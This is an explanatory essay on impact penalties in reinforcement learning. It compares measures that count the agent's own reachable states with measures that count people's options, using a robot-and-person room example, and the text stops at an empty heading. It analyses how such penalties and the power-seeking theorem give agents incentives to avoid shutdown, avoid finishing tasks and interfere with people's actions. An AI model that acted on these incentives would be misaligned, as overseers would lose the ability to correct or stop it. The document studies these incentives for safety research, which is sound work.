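# Whose options count? Agent-centric and agent-independent measures of reachability, and what they say about shutdown

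## Reachability, option value and impact penalties

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward in proportion to the change the agent causes. It is meant to make the agent do its job and leave the rest of the world alone, without anyone having to list everything the agent must not touch. Many such penalties are based on counting options, and they reduce the agent's reward when its actions close off states of the world that could otherwise still come about. The count depends on reachability, which is how surely and how soon some actor can bring about a given state from the present one.

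The main proposals date from 2018 to 2020 and come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward. Researchers tested them mostly in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The problem now also arises in ordinary computing. *Planarian* (2026), on saving and restoring the state in which AI agents work, lists deleted files, wrong software packages and bad database writes among the harmful side effects of agents that run commands without human review. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) still describes side-effect avoidance as penalising an agent for making states unreachable.

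### States, actions and rewards

The standard description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks into five parts. A state describes the world at one moment. An action is something the agent can do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A discount factor, γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected total of discounted reward.

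The model has only one agent. People, weather and other machines have no actions of their own in this notation, and the transition probabilities account for whatever they do.

### The side-effects problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the others, so the agent will accept a great deal of disruption for a very small gain on the task.

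It is less obvious why change as such should count against the agent. Amodei and colleagues argued that the present state of things may already reflect what people want, so disruptions tend to be bad on average. The other argument, which leads to reachability, is that there is value in keeping future possibilities open before anyone knows which of them people will want. This is called option value. Economists have a closely related concept, "quasi-option value", which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision and credits to work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry in 1974.

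Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, applied this to agents. They argue that side effects matter because someone may later give the agent another task in the same environment, and nobody yet knows what that task will be. Breaking a vase, for example, rules out every future task that involves putting flowers in it. Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, agreed on the podcast AXRP that breaking the vase would not matter in a throwaway environment with no later tasks. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, started from a different worry, that the designer has specified the wrong reward function and will want to correct it. An agent that remains able to pursue many different objectives can probably still pursue the right one.

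### Measuring reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy and N is the number of steps that policy takes to get from x to y. E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is the value for the policy that is best at getting to y. The γ in this formula is a discount factor for reachability, which a designer can set separately from the one for reward.

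Reachability reflects both how likely the agent is to get to a state and how soon. Suppose γ is 0.9. A state the agent is certain to reach in one step has a reachability of 0.9, and one it is certain to reach in ten steps has about 0.35. A state it can never reach has an infinite N and a reachability of 0, while every state has a reachability of 1 from itself. If the only route to y is a single step that works half the time and otherwise makes y permanently unreachable, R is 0.45.

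To calculate it, set R(y; y) to 1 and work backwards. For any other state x,

R(x; y) = γ · max over a of Σ p(z | x, a) · R(z; y)

where a is an action, p(z | x, a) is the probability that it leads to state z, and the sum runs over all possible next states.

Setting γ to 1 gives undiscounted reachability, which reduces to the highest probability of ever getting to y:

R(x; y) = max over π of P(N < ∞)

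In a deterministic world, undiscounted reachability is 1 if the agent can reach the state and 0 if it can't. A penalty based on it ignores any change the agent can reverse, however long that takes. A penalty based on discounted reachability also penalizes delay. If the agent breaks a vase but can glue it back together, the intact vase is still reachable in the undiscounted sense, but reaching it takes longer than if the agent had walked around the vase.

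### From reachability to a penalty

With an impact penalty in place, the agent receives at each step

r − β · d(s; b)

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has arrived at, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The weight is there to separate necessary effects from needless ones. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. Walking through the vase saves only a few steps, so there the penalty should win. Krakovna's advice on AXRP for choosing β was to begin so high that the agent does nothing and then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that this can jump straight from an idle agent to an unsafe one.

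The simplest candidate for d is 1 − R(s; b), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But any irreversible action raises it to its maximum of 1, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed this problem in a gridworld where the agent must push a box aside to reach its goal. The shortest route jams the box in a corner permanently, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Neither route lets the agent restore the original layout exactly, so the penalty was the same for both and the agent took the shorter one.

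Their remedy was relative reachability, which looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state y. Each term is the reachability of y from the baseline minus its reachability from the agent's current state, or zero if that difference is negative. The penalty is the average of these terms. In the box world this gave near-optimal behaviour, because a box in the corner puts many more states out of reach. The formula weights every state equally, which is a strong assumption. Krakovna said on AXRP that a useful impact measure probably needs some information about human preferences, and that the weights are one place to put it.

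Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces the list of states with a list of reward functions. Write V₁(s) for the most discounted reward an agent could earn from state s under the first reward function on the list, V₂(s) for the second, and so on up to n. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues give it, the measure is

d(s; b) = (1/n) · Σ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

The original version uses a set of reward functions to compare the value of taking an action with the value of doing nothing, then adds up the differences and divides the total by a scaling term. The reward functions need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random and found that five were enough in their gridworlds. Relative reachability is close to a special case, with one reward function per state that gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state.

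The two formulas also differ in which changes they penalize. Relative reachability, as written, is a decrease-only penalty, since taking the maximum with 0 discards gains. Attainable utility is an absolute penalty, because it takes the absolute value and so counts gains and losses alike. A designer can change either one, using an absolute value in the first formula or a cut-off at 0 in the second. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute form with off-switches in mind.

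### What to compare with

The baseline b still has to be specified. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a value against which to judge performance. Three baselines are in common use.

The starting-state baseline compares the present with the moment the agent began. This works when only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause, and can lower its penalty by preventing them. Preventing such changes to keep options open, even when they are a person's own choice, is called interference. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, while the agent has an unrelated errand on the other side of the restaurant. Agents with a relative-reachability or attainable-utility penalty measured against the starting state took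 the dish off the belt, because once the sushi was eaten, they could no longer reach any state that contains it.

Krakovna and colleagues later formally defined interference. Their definition removes the task reward, leaving only the option-preserving part of the agent's objective. If some policy then scores better than the default course of action, such as doing nothing, the objective contains an incentive to interfere. Their proof that a baseline removes this incentive holds only for deterministic environments, and Krakovna told AXRP that the definition was not yet final.

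The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in had the agent never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen. "Never acted" can mean that nobody ever switched the agent on, as in an early proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. Krakovna and colleagues instead give the agent a "do nothing" action, which has the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. The known weakness of this baseline is offsetting. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid a penalty, because the vase broke in the comparison world.

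The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent skipped its last action. The agent is penalized for each effect once, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing it afterwards. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline partly because it avoids penalizing one action several times. Comparing only the states one step later would miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands the breakage is already part of the baseline. Designers therefore simulate what follows from the action and from inaction, with the agent idle afterwards in both cases, and compare the results.

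### A room with a robot and a person

A small example illustrates these definitions with numbers. A room has a door (open or closed), a vase (intact or broken) and a high shutter (up or down), which gives eight configurations. For now, a state is just a configuration and doesn't include where anyone stands or whether the robot is running. The robot can change all three objects. The person can open and close the door and can break the vase, but cannot reach the shutter. A broken vase stays broken. At the start, the door is closed, the vase is intact and the shutter is down.

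Suppose the robot walks into the vase and breaks it. Before the accident it could reach all eight configurations, and afterwards it can reach only the four with a broken vase. Undiscounted reachability falls from 1 to 0 for the four configurations with an intact vase and stays at 1 for the other four, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 4/8.

Opening the door incurs no penalty on this count, because the robot can close it again. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and one change per step, the penalty is about 0.45 for breaking the vase and about 0.045 for opening the door. Opening the door is now penalized because it puts each of the four closed-door configurations one step further away.

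The table gives the undiscounted penalty at the moment each of three events occurs. The two inaction baselines give the same penalty for each event, provided the robot has been idle until then.

| Event | Against the starting state | Against inaction, decrease-only | Against inaction, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot breaks the vase | 4/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 |
| The person breaks the vase while the robot stands idle | 4/8 | 0 | 0 |
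| The robot steadies a vase that a draught would have tipped over | 0 | 0 | 4/8 |

The second row shows the sushi problem again. With the starting state as the baseline, the robot scores better if it keeps the person away from the vase. In the last row, the robot incurs the absolute penalty for preserving four configurations that would otherwise have been lost.

Each of these figures counts what the robot can reach. The maximum in R is over the robot's policies, and the transition probabilities account for both the person's behaviour and the draught. This is the usual convention. In discussing why agents tend to preserve options, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) defines Reach(s) as the states reachable from s by some policy of the agent's own. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call relative reachability and attainable utility "indexical" measures because both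 depend on what the agent itself can attain.

There are also broader reasons to care about side effects. Amodei and colleagues saw avoiding them as a proxy for not harming the interests of others, including people. The person in the room may want the vase for flowers whether or not a robot is there to arrange them. The person also can't reach the same configurations as the robot. Working alone from the starting configuration, the person can reach four, all with the shutter down. The formula for R specifies a starting state and a target state, but not who must be able to get from one to the other. A designer could therefore take the maximum over the person's actions instead of the robot's, or over those of any capable actor, and some later measures do count other people's options.

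## Deciding whose options to count

Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility as two cases of one formula:

d(s; b) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Here x ranges over what the designer chooses to track, which is states in relative reachability and reward functions in attainable utility. Vₓ is how well the agent could do at x, wₓ is the weight on x, and f either discards gains or counts them along with losses. Only V refers to an actor, so a designer can change whose options count without changing the weights, f or the baseline.

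### Four counts for one room

In the room with the robot and the person, the designer has four natural choices of what to count. The first is what the robot can bring about, as in the early measures. The second is what the person can bring about alone (unassisted reach), and the third is what the person can bring about with the robot's help (assisted reach). The fourth is what any actor with the robot's abilities could bring about, whether or not this particular robot is running.

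The figures below use undiscounted reachability. Each entry is the number of configurations that an event puts out of reach, divided by eight. Shutdown is permanent and leaves the door, the vase and the shutter as they are. It affects who can reach a configuration, but the configurations don't include whether the robot is on or off.

The robot's own count is calculated as if the person stands still. The formula treats the person as part of the environment, so if the person could move, they could open the door after the shutdown, and the open door would count as one of the switched-off robot's options. The unassisted count is calculated as if the robot is idle, and the assisted count as if the robot carries out any request.

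Besides shutdown and the broken vase, the table has two new events. In one, the robot permanently jams the shutter down. In the other, it closes the door and moves the handle up to where only a robot can reach it.

| Whose reach | Configurations at the start | Permanent shutdown | Broken vase | Jammed shutter | Raised door handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own | 8 | 7/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 0 |
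| The person's, unassisted | 4 | 0 | 2/8 | 0 | 2/8 |
| The person's, assisted | 8 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 0 |
| Any actor with the robot's abilities | 8 | 0 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 0 |

The robot can initially reach all eight configurations. Once it is off, it can't change anything, but the present configuration still counts because every state has a reachability of 1 from itself. The loss from shutdown is therefore 7/8. Breaking the vase gives a loss of only 4/8, so shutdown scores as the worse harm. Breaking the vase and jamming the shutter together would give a loss of 6/8, and the robot would have to fix all three objects in place permanently to match shutdown. Discounting doesn't change the order. With γ at 0.9 and one change per step, the loss is about 0.73 for shutdown and about 0.45 for the vase.

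The person working alone can reach four configurations, all with the shutter down. Switching off the robot removes none of them, and breaking the vase removes two. With the robot's help, the person can reach eight. Shutdown then removes the four with the shutter up, and breaking the vase removes the four with the vase intact, so the losses are equal. For an actor with the robot's abilities, shutting down one robot removes none, but breaking the vase still removes four.

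The last two columns show a gap in each approach. When the shutter jams, the person's unassisted reach stays the same, because the person could never move it alone. A penalty based on that count gives a robot no reason to spare anything people can't reach by themselves, which would include most of what people use machines for. When the handle is raised, the person can no longer work the door, but the robot can and will open it on request, so only the unassisted count falls.

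### Why the early measures counted the agent's options

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Alex Turner, lead author of *Conservative Agency*, why one would measure what the robot can no longer do. If a robot breaks Filan's vase, the loss seems to be that Filan can no longer put it on the table. Filan suggested that the robot's abilities might be easier to specify, since the designer already knows what actions it has. Turner agreed that this was a big part of the reason, and he did not know how to deal with the problems of quantifying a human's action space.

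The method of Turner and colleagues saves the designer considerable work, because the designer never has to specify who else is present, what they can do or what they want. The agent learns how well it could serve each auxiliary reward function (the extra reward functions that make up the penalty) by the same trial and error through which it learns its task. After every step, it updates one set of values for the task and one for each auxiliary function.

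The agent's abilities are also a proxy for whether correcting the reward function will still do any good, which the designer does care about. Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated game of such corrections, where the aim is to do well over the whole game. Damage from some mistakes remains after the reward function is corrected. A factory robot that has smashed expensive equipment under the wrong reward function can't use that equipment under the right one. Since the same robot will carry out the corrected objective, its remaining abilities limit what the correction can achieve.

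On AXRP, Turner turned this into an argument about people. If people can still correct the robot, and the corrected robot can still do the right thing, then there is a limit to how far people's prospects can have fallen, because they can at least get what the corrected robot would deliver. Turner added that this requires the robot's ability to achieve a goal to be a fair measure of the value people would get, which it isn't always. For example, a robot might be able to get through more coffee per minute than a person could.

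The experimental support is indirect. Turner said on AXRP that in follow-up work in larger environments, a single auxiliary goal chosen without any information about the right one was enough for good performance. This suggests that an agent's abilities tend to rise and fall together. But the original gridworld experiments scored each agent on its task and on whether it caused one particular side effect, such as bumping into a pacing human, and did not measure what the human could still do afterwards.

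While the robot is running, its reach is a reasonable proxy for what its designers could have it do next. The proxy fails at shutdown. Someone who switches the robot off for good has decided that it will do nothing next, and may have another robot available, but the robot's own count still falls by seven-eighths. Something similar happened in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds when an agent finished its job. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing under any auxiliary function, so the penalty rose to its full scaled value. The agent's net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty, so with λ above 1 the agent never went to the goal.

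Turner also gives a reason for focusing on the agent that doesn't depend on the proxy. The agent's own power, meaning its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, may be what needs limiting. Turner conjectures that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and an agent may gain it at people's expense. If the objective removes the incentive to gain power, the agent has little reason to take options away from people, and nobody has to specify who those people are.

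Suppose the robot in the room copies a master key to the whole building. The person can still do everything they could before, so a count of the person's options stays the same until the robot uses the key. If the list of states covers the building, the robot's own count rises as soon as it copies the key, and an absolute penalty applies then.

This is a good argument for penalizing the agent's gains, but it doesn't justify penalizing the agent's losses, and shutdown is a loss. A designer who accepts it could penalize gains in the agent's reach and losses in people's reach, each with its own weight. Turner acknowledges that limiting power holds back an agent with good goals as much as one with bad goals.

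### The case for counting people's options

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) object that earlier work on side effects, including relative reachability and attainable utility, considers only how an agent's actions affect the agent's own future abilities. They start from a remark by Amodei and colleagues that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The same effect can be good for one party and bad for another.

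One of their examples is an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it for its whole shift, long after it last needs it. The agent can return the tool at any time, so it has lost none of its own options, but everyone else who needs the tool has to wait.

When the agent finishes, their remedy adds a term to its reward. The term is what they call a caring coefficient multiplied by the expected value, to whoever acts next, of the state the agent leaves behind. If the coefficient is 0, the agent ignores everyone else. A version closer to an impact penalty caps the term at its value in the starting state, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off.

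An agent that counts other people's prospects may still be unwilling to stop. The term for those prospects applies only at the end, so an agent that expects it to be negative may do better by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will finish if every step carries a negative reward, there is no discounting, and some policy is certain to finish from every state.

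Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, similarly object that the earlier measures quantify what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's perspective and do not measure human capability. Their own measure starts with a person and a goal, defined as a set of states the person would like the world to be in. The person's capability for that goal is the discounted probability of attaining it. They describe the result as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

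Heitzig and Potham's capability measure differs from the reachability formula in two ways. Krakovna and colleagues' R uses the best policy available, whereas Heitzig and Potham use a model of what the person would actually do when pursuing the goal. Someone who doesn't know that a door is unlocked may never try it, and the capability reflects that. Heitzig and Potham also include the robot's behaviour in the probability, so they measure assisted reach.

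Their robot doesn't know the person's goal. It responds only to the state of the world, so it can help with a particular wish only if that wish is part of the state, for example as a spoken request. The assisted row in the table assumes the best case, where the robot receives and obeys every request.

Heitzig and Potham express a person's power in bits. Someone who can choose any of k goals and be sure of attaining it has log₂ k bits. Leaving discounting aside, the person in the room has 3 bits with the robot's help, and either the shutdown or the broken vase reduces this to 2.

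These objections seem right about the aim. Apart from the danger of the agent gaining power, it is hard to think of a reason to care about a robot's options other than what someone could use the robot for. The agent-centric count can still be the better estimate when nobody has a decent model of the people involved. If the designer leaves a person, or one of their options, out of the model, the robot can take away the missing options without penalty. A count of the robot's own reach would still fall when the robot broke the vase, even if the designer had forgotten who owned it. But this defence depends on the robot's reach changing roughly in step with people's, as it does with the vase but not with shutdown.

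When there is more than one person, the designer also has to combine their counts. Suppose two people can each reach four configurations. The robot gives the first person a pole for working the shutter, moves the door handle out of the second person's reach, and then stands idle. On their own, the first person can now reach eight configurations and the second only two. The sum has risen from eight to ten, even though the second person can no longer use the door.

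Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I)

where I is each person's power in bits, the sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total favours the least powerful. With ξ at 1 and discounting left aside, P in this example falls from 1 to about 0.68. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a separate caring coefficient for each agent, or a version that looks only at whoever is expected to end up worst off.

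### Option value in economics

Economists faced a similar question about who holds an option, and they answered that it is the people who might want to use it. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that some goods people consume individually also have a collective side, and that subsidizing them may serve social welfare when private firms can't supply them profitably.

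Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, discuss Weisbrod's example of a privately owned park with a unique resource, such as the trees of Sequoia National Park. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay and still can't cover the costs, so on the owner's figures the park should close. Other people would pay something to keep the possibility of a visit, but the owner has no way to charge them. Their willingness to pay counts even if they never come. Closing is efficient only if visitors' fees and the value of these options together fall short of the costs.

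The owner's accounts have the same defect as an agent-centric measure. They may accurately describe the owner's position, but they leave out people who would lose something if the park closed.

Weisbrod thought that option value would be significant only where people buy a good rarely and unpredictably and can't store it for later, and where restarting production is very expensive. The economist Long replied in 1967 that it depends on whether the good has a close substitute. Reiling and Anderson add the lack of a close substitute to Weisbrod's conditions, but they require only that future purchases be uncertain, not that they be infrequent. An ordinary vase, which anyone can replace, has little option value by Long's test, while an heirloom may have a lot. Relative reachability with equal weights treats the two alike. Economists had not solved the weighting problem either, since Reiling and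 Anderson note that nobody had yet measured option value in practice.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs reduces its net benefits in some important cases, so an efficient policy generally restricts the activity somewhat. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* distinguishes quasi-option value, which grew out of this work, from option value in Weisbrod's tradition, which depends on people's attitudes to risk. Quasi-option value arises even for someone who cares only about average outcomes.

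The OECD explains the value of waiting with a forest that someone could clear for farming. In the example, the farmland would certainly be worth 120, while the forest is equally likely to be worth 200 or 20. Someone who has to decide today compares 120 with an average of 110 and clears the forest. Someone who can wait until the forest's value is known will keep it if it is worth 200 and clear it if it is worth 20, for an average of 160. If waiting costs nothing, it is worth 40, the difference between 160 and 120.

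This reasoning requires somebody who will know more later and still be able to choose. In Turner and colleagues' repeated game, the designer learns what the reward function should have been and needs a robot that can still act on it. In the room, the person may find out next week that the vase is needed for flowers, and can't use it if it is broken. Shutting down the robot leaves that choice open, though the person can then have the shutter raised only if another robot is available.

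The OECD also reports practical evidence suggesting that it matters whose benefits are counted. In a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, uncertainty justified extra conservation, but quasi-option value mattered considerably less than more conventional valuation questions, such as how to value the forests' effects on the rest of the world.

### What the designer needs to know

To count what the robot itself can reach, a designer needs a list of states or reward functions, plus either a model of what the robot's actions do or enough training for the robot to learn the values directly. In this room, counting what any actor with the robot's abilities could reach requires little more, because the designer does the same calculation but ignores whether the robot is switched on.

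It is hard to decide what a hypothetical actor should be able to do. If the actor could mend the vase perfectly, the undiscounted penalty for breaking the vase would be 0. If it were no more capable than the person, the robot could jam the shutter without penalty. The designer also has to know whether such an actor would be available. If this is the only robot in the building, the penalty of 0 for shutdown leaves out a real loss, because nobody else can raise the shutter.

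Measuring unassisted reach requires knowing who the people are, what each can do while the robot is idle, and how the robot's actions change that. Estimating this is a substantial problem, but the designer may not need a complete description. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues require only a set of possible value functions and a probability for each, with no list of agents or their actions. Someone still has to supply those probabilities, and the agent must be able to recognize when it has finished. Heitzig and Potham need a model of how people would behave given each possible goal and a model of how the world responds, but no knowledge of people's actual goals.

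For assisted reach, the designer also has to predict how the robot will behave, because that affects what the person can achieve with help. The robot's behaviour depends in turn on an objective that includes the person's reach. Heitzig and Potham assume a finite world in which no state recurs, so the designer can start from the final states and work backwards. The room doesn't meet that condition because the door can open and close again, so the designer would have to add a clock and a time limit. The designer would also have to decide whether losing the robot's help counts as damage when the person switches the robot off.

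## Modelling shutdown, and when it leaves the agent no options

The loss of 7/8 for switching off the robot depends on what "off" means in the model. The figure comes from assuming that the robot, once off, can still reach one configuration, the one the room is already in. A designer could just as easily assume that it can reach none, or all eight, even though the person presses the same button in the same room each time.

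### Four models of one off switch

Many models represent shutdown as an absorbing state, which an agent can enter but never leave. In the room, this would be a ninth state called "off", alongside the eight configurations. The robot can reach none of the eight from "off", so the loss is 8/8. Because "off" contains no information about the room, the model no longer distinguishes an intact vase from a broken one after shutdown, even though the person still can.

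Turner and colleagues use an off state of this kind in a short calculation. An auxiliary reward function that gives 1 for every step the agent is on has a value of 1/(1 − γ) for an agent that stays on forever and 0 for one that is off. With the γ of 0.996 from their experiments, the first value is 250.

Other models end the episode, meaning the current run of the task, when someone switches off the agent. There is then no next state, so the robot again reaches none of the eight configurations, and learning algorithms treat all later reward as 0. An absorbing off state, by contrast, can have its own reward, which the agent goes on collecting, so under some reward functions it is the best place to be. An ended episode is worth exactly 0 under every reward function, which is poor if the other rewards are positive and good if they are negative. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out in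 *AI Safety Gridworlds* that an agent in this position can gain by either preventing its shutdown or causing it, unless it expects a future reward of exactly 0 anyway.

In Leike and colleagues' off-switch gridworld, the agent freezes in place while the rest of the world keeps running. There, a robot crossing a warehouse has to pass a square where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted. If interrupted, it stays on the square until the episode ends and loses a point at every step. A frozen robot in the room can reach only the present configuration, provided nothing else moves. The 7/8 figure assumes this model of shutdown.

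If the person does move, the frozen robot's count goes up. If the person is certain to open the door, break the vase and then close the door, the room passes through four configurations, and the robot's count includes all four.

In the remaining model, the person can restart the robot. If a restart is certain, the robot can still reach all eight configurations and the undiscounted loss is 0. If the robot is restarted only with probability p, and the person changes nothing else in the room in the meantime, the loss is (7/8)(1 − p). Shutdown has a smaller loss than breaking the vase when p is above 3/7. Discounting adds a loss for the delay. With γ at 0.9, a pause of ten steps gives a loss of about 0.48, slightly more than the 0.45 for breaking the vase.

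The person may well change the robot's objective before restarting it. This doesn't affect the count, because R uses the best policy for reaching each configuration, not the policy the robot will actually follow. That suits a designer who wants to be able to correct the robot. But the count now depends on the person's willingness to restart the robot, which the robot may be able to influence.

| Model of shutdown | Configurations the robot can reach afterwards | Undiscounted loss |
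|---|---|---|
| Absorbing off state | None | 8/8 |
| End of the episode | None | 8/8 |
| Frozen in place, with the person standing still | One | 7/8 |
| Off, with a certain restart | Eight | 0 |

The choice of how to model shutdown can change experimental results. Krakovna and colleagues found that decrease-only and absolute penalties led to different behaviour in a gridworld where the off switch ends the episode. They note that this difference does not appear in Leike and colleagues' gridworld, where the agent gets stuck instead.

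### Doing nothing and being off

Doing nothing for one step has the same effect as being off for that step, so after a hundred steps the inaction baseline describes a room in which the robot has been off the whole time. But relative reachability scores each configuration by the best that any policy could achieve from that room, and the available policies include opening the door and raising the shutter. The measure therefore still counts the robot as able to reach all eight configurations.

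If the person now switches off the robot for good and the designer uses the frozen model, the count is one, even though the door, the vase, the shutter and the robot are in the same positions as in the baseline. The whole loss of 7/8 comes from assuming that, at the next step, the idle robot can start moving again and the switched-off robot can't.

This is technically consistent, because doing nothing amounts to the restart model with a guaranteed restart after every step. The assumption is also hard to give up. If the idle robot had to stay idle in the calculation, every configuration could reach only itself. Any change would then give a loss of 1/8, whether it was opening the door, breaking the vase, or both breaking the vase and jamming the shutter. The measure would no longer distinguish small changes from large ones. The designer could instead count the switched-off robot as able to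 act, which would make the loss from shutdown zero.

The version for the stepwise inaction baseline takes a weighted average of what the agent could reach from each point in the simulated idle stretch after an action. The point k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ. This version makes the same assumption at every point, because it always treats the agent as ready to act.

### Finishing the task

An agent also loses its options when it completes its job. In the attainable utility experiments, an episode ended when the agent reached its goal, when 20 steps had passed, or when the off switch took effect. Reaching the goal therefore ruled out any later reward, just as shutdown did.

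Turner and colleagues gave the agent, at each step,

r(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here r is the task reward and ∅ is the do-nothing action. Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could earn under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s. The sum in the denominator is the scaling term.

Suppose two auxiliary functions are worth 100 and 150 to an agent that waits, and both values drop to 0 if the agent's next step reaches the goal. The penalty before scaling is 250 and the scaling term is also 250, so the scaled penalty is 1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, which leaves the agent with 1 − λ after the penalty is weighted by λ. The result is the same for any number of auxiliary functions and any positive values. At the default λ of 0.67, the agent's reward for finishing was 0.33.

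The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were never negative, so losing options cannot raise the fraction above 1. Completing the task therefore counts as the largest possible loss.

The room example shows how disproportionate this is. Suppose the robot's errand ends the episode, and the designer draws many auxiliary functions at random, with the reward for each configuration uniform between 0 and 1. With γ close to 1, the best policy for any of these functions is to move to the reachable configuration with the highest reward and stay there. The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), which is 8/9 for all eight configurations and 4/5 for the four with a broken vase. Breaking the vase therefore lowers average attainable utility by a tenth, while finishing the errand lowers it to zero.

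If the reward for the errand is 1, the robot will finish it only when λ is below 1, which keeps the penalty for breaking the vase below 0.1. If breaking the vase is worth more than 0.1 to the robot, no value of λ will both protect the vase and get the errand done. This problem did not show up in the gridworlds because a short cut there saved only a few steps.

It also interferes with the usual way of choosing the weight, which is to start high and lower it until the agent becomes useful. This agent starts finishing its errands at about λ = 1 whether or not the room contains anything fragile, so we can't learn much about side effects from the weight at which it becomes useful.

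The figures depend on how the ending is modelled. If the errand led to an absorbing off state with its own random reward, the robot would have nine places to settle beforehand, with an average best reward of 9/10, and afterwards only the off state, with an average reward of 1/2. The fraction would then be about 0.44 instead of 1. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments with relative reachability also left more room for a penalty, because reaching the goal earned a reward of 50. Their penalty can't exceed 1 before weighting, so the final step was still worth taking at any weight below 50. The researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever performed best.

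### The power-seeking theorem

An agent may also avoid shutdown when its objective contains no impact penalty. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that keeping more options open tends to be optimal for most reward functions.

Suppose an agent is at a fork that is the only way into either branch. Everything it could go on to do on the left has a counterpart on the right, with different states playing the same parts, and the right branch may offer more. The theorem is that going right is then optimal at least as often as going left. That is, if the rewards in any reward function are rearranged among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour right over left as favour left over right. The proof pairs each version that favours left with one that favours right, obtained by swapping the rewards of the left-hand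 states with those of their counterparts.

The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize average reward per step over an unlimited future. Only where such an agent ends up affects this average. With an absorbing off state, the robot in the room can settle in any of nine states, the eight configurations and "off". If all nine rewards are different, "off" has the highest reward in exactly one-ninth of the ways to reshuffle them among the states. In the other eight-ninths, the best policy is to stay on. Staying on is optimal more often because it lets the robot settle in any of the eight configurations, while shutting down allows only one outcome.

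Each configuration of the room also ranks highest only one-ninth of the time, so the robot usually won't settle in any particular one. But it can pass through a configuration on the way to another, whereas it can't leave "off". Turner and colleagues make the same point about the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost can reach only the final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

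This is a claim about optimal policies in general, separate from the claim that a penalty adds a survival incentive. Suppose the robot has finished its errand and will earn 0 from now on, whether it is on or off. Without a penalty, it has no reason to prefer either. With an agent-centric penalty of weight β, measured against a world in which the robot stays on, the robot incurs a penalty of 7β/8 for being off in the frozen model. The penalty creates all of this incentive to stay on, and the designer can calculate it without knowing anything about "most" reward functions.

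Suppose the errand is unfinished and worth 10, and there is no penalty. The robot still does better by avoiding shutdown, because it would otherwise lose the 10. Removing the robot's survival from the penalty does not change that motive.

### Objections to the theorem

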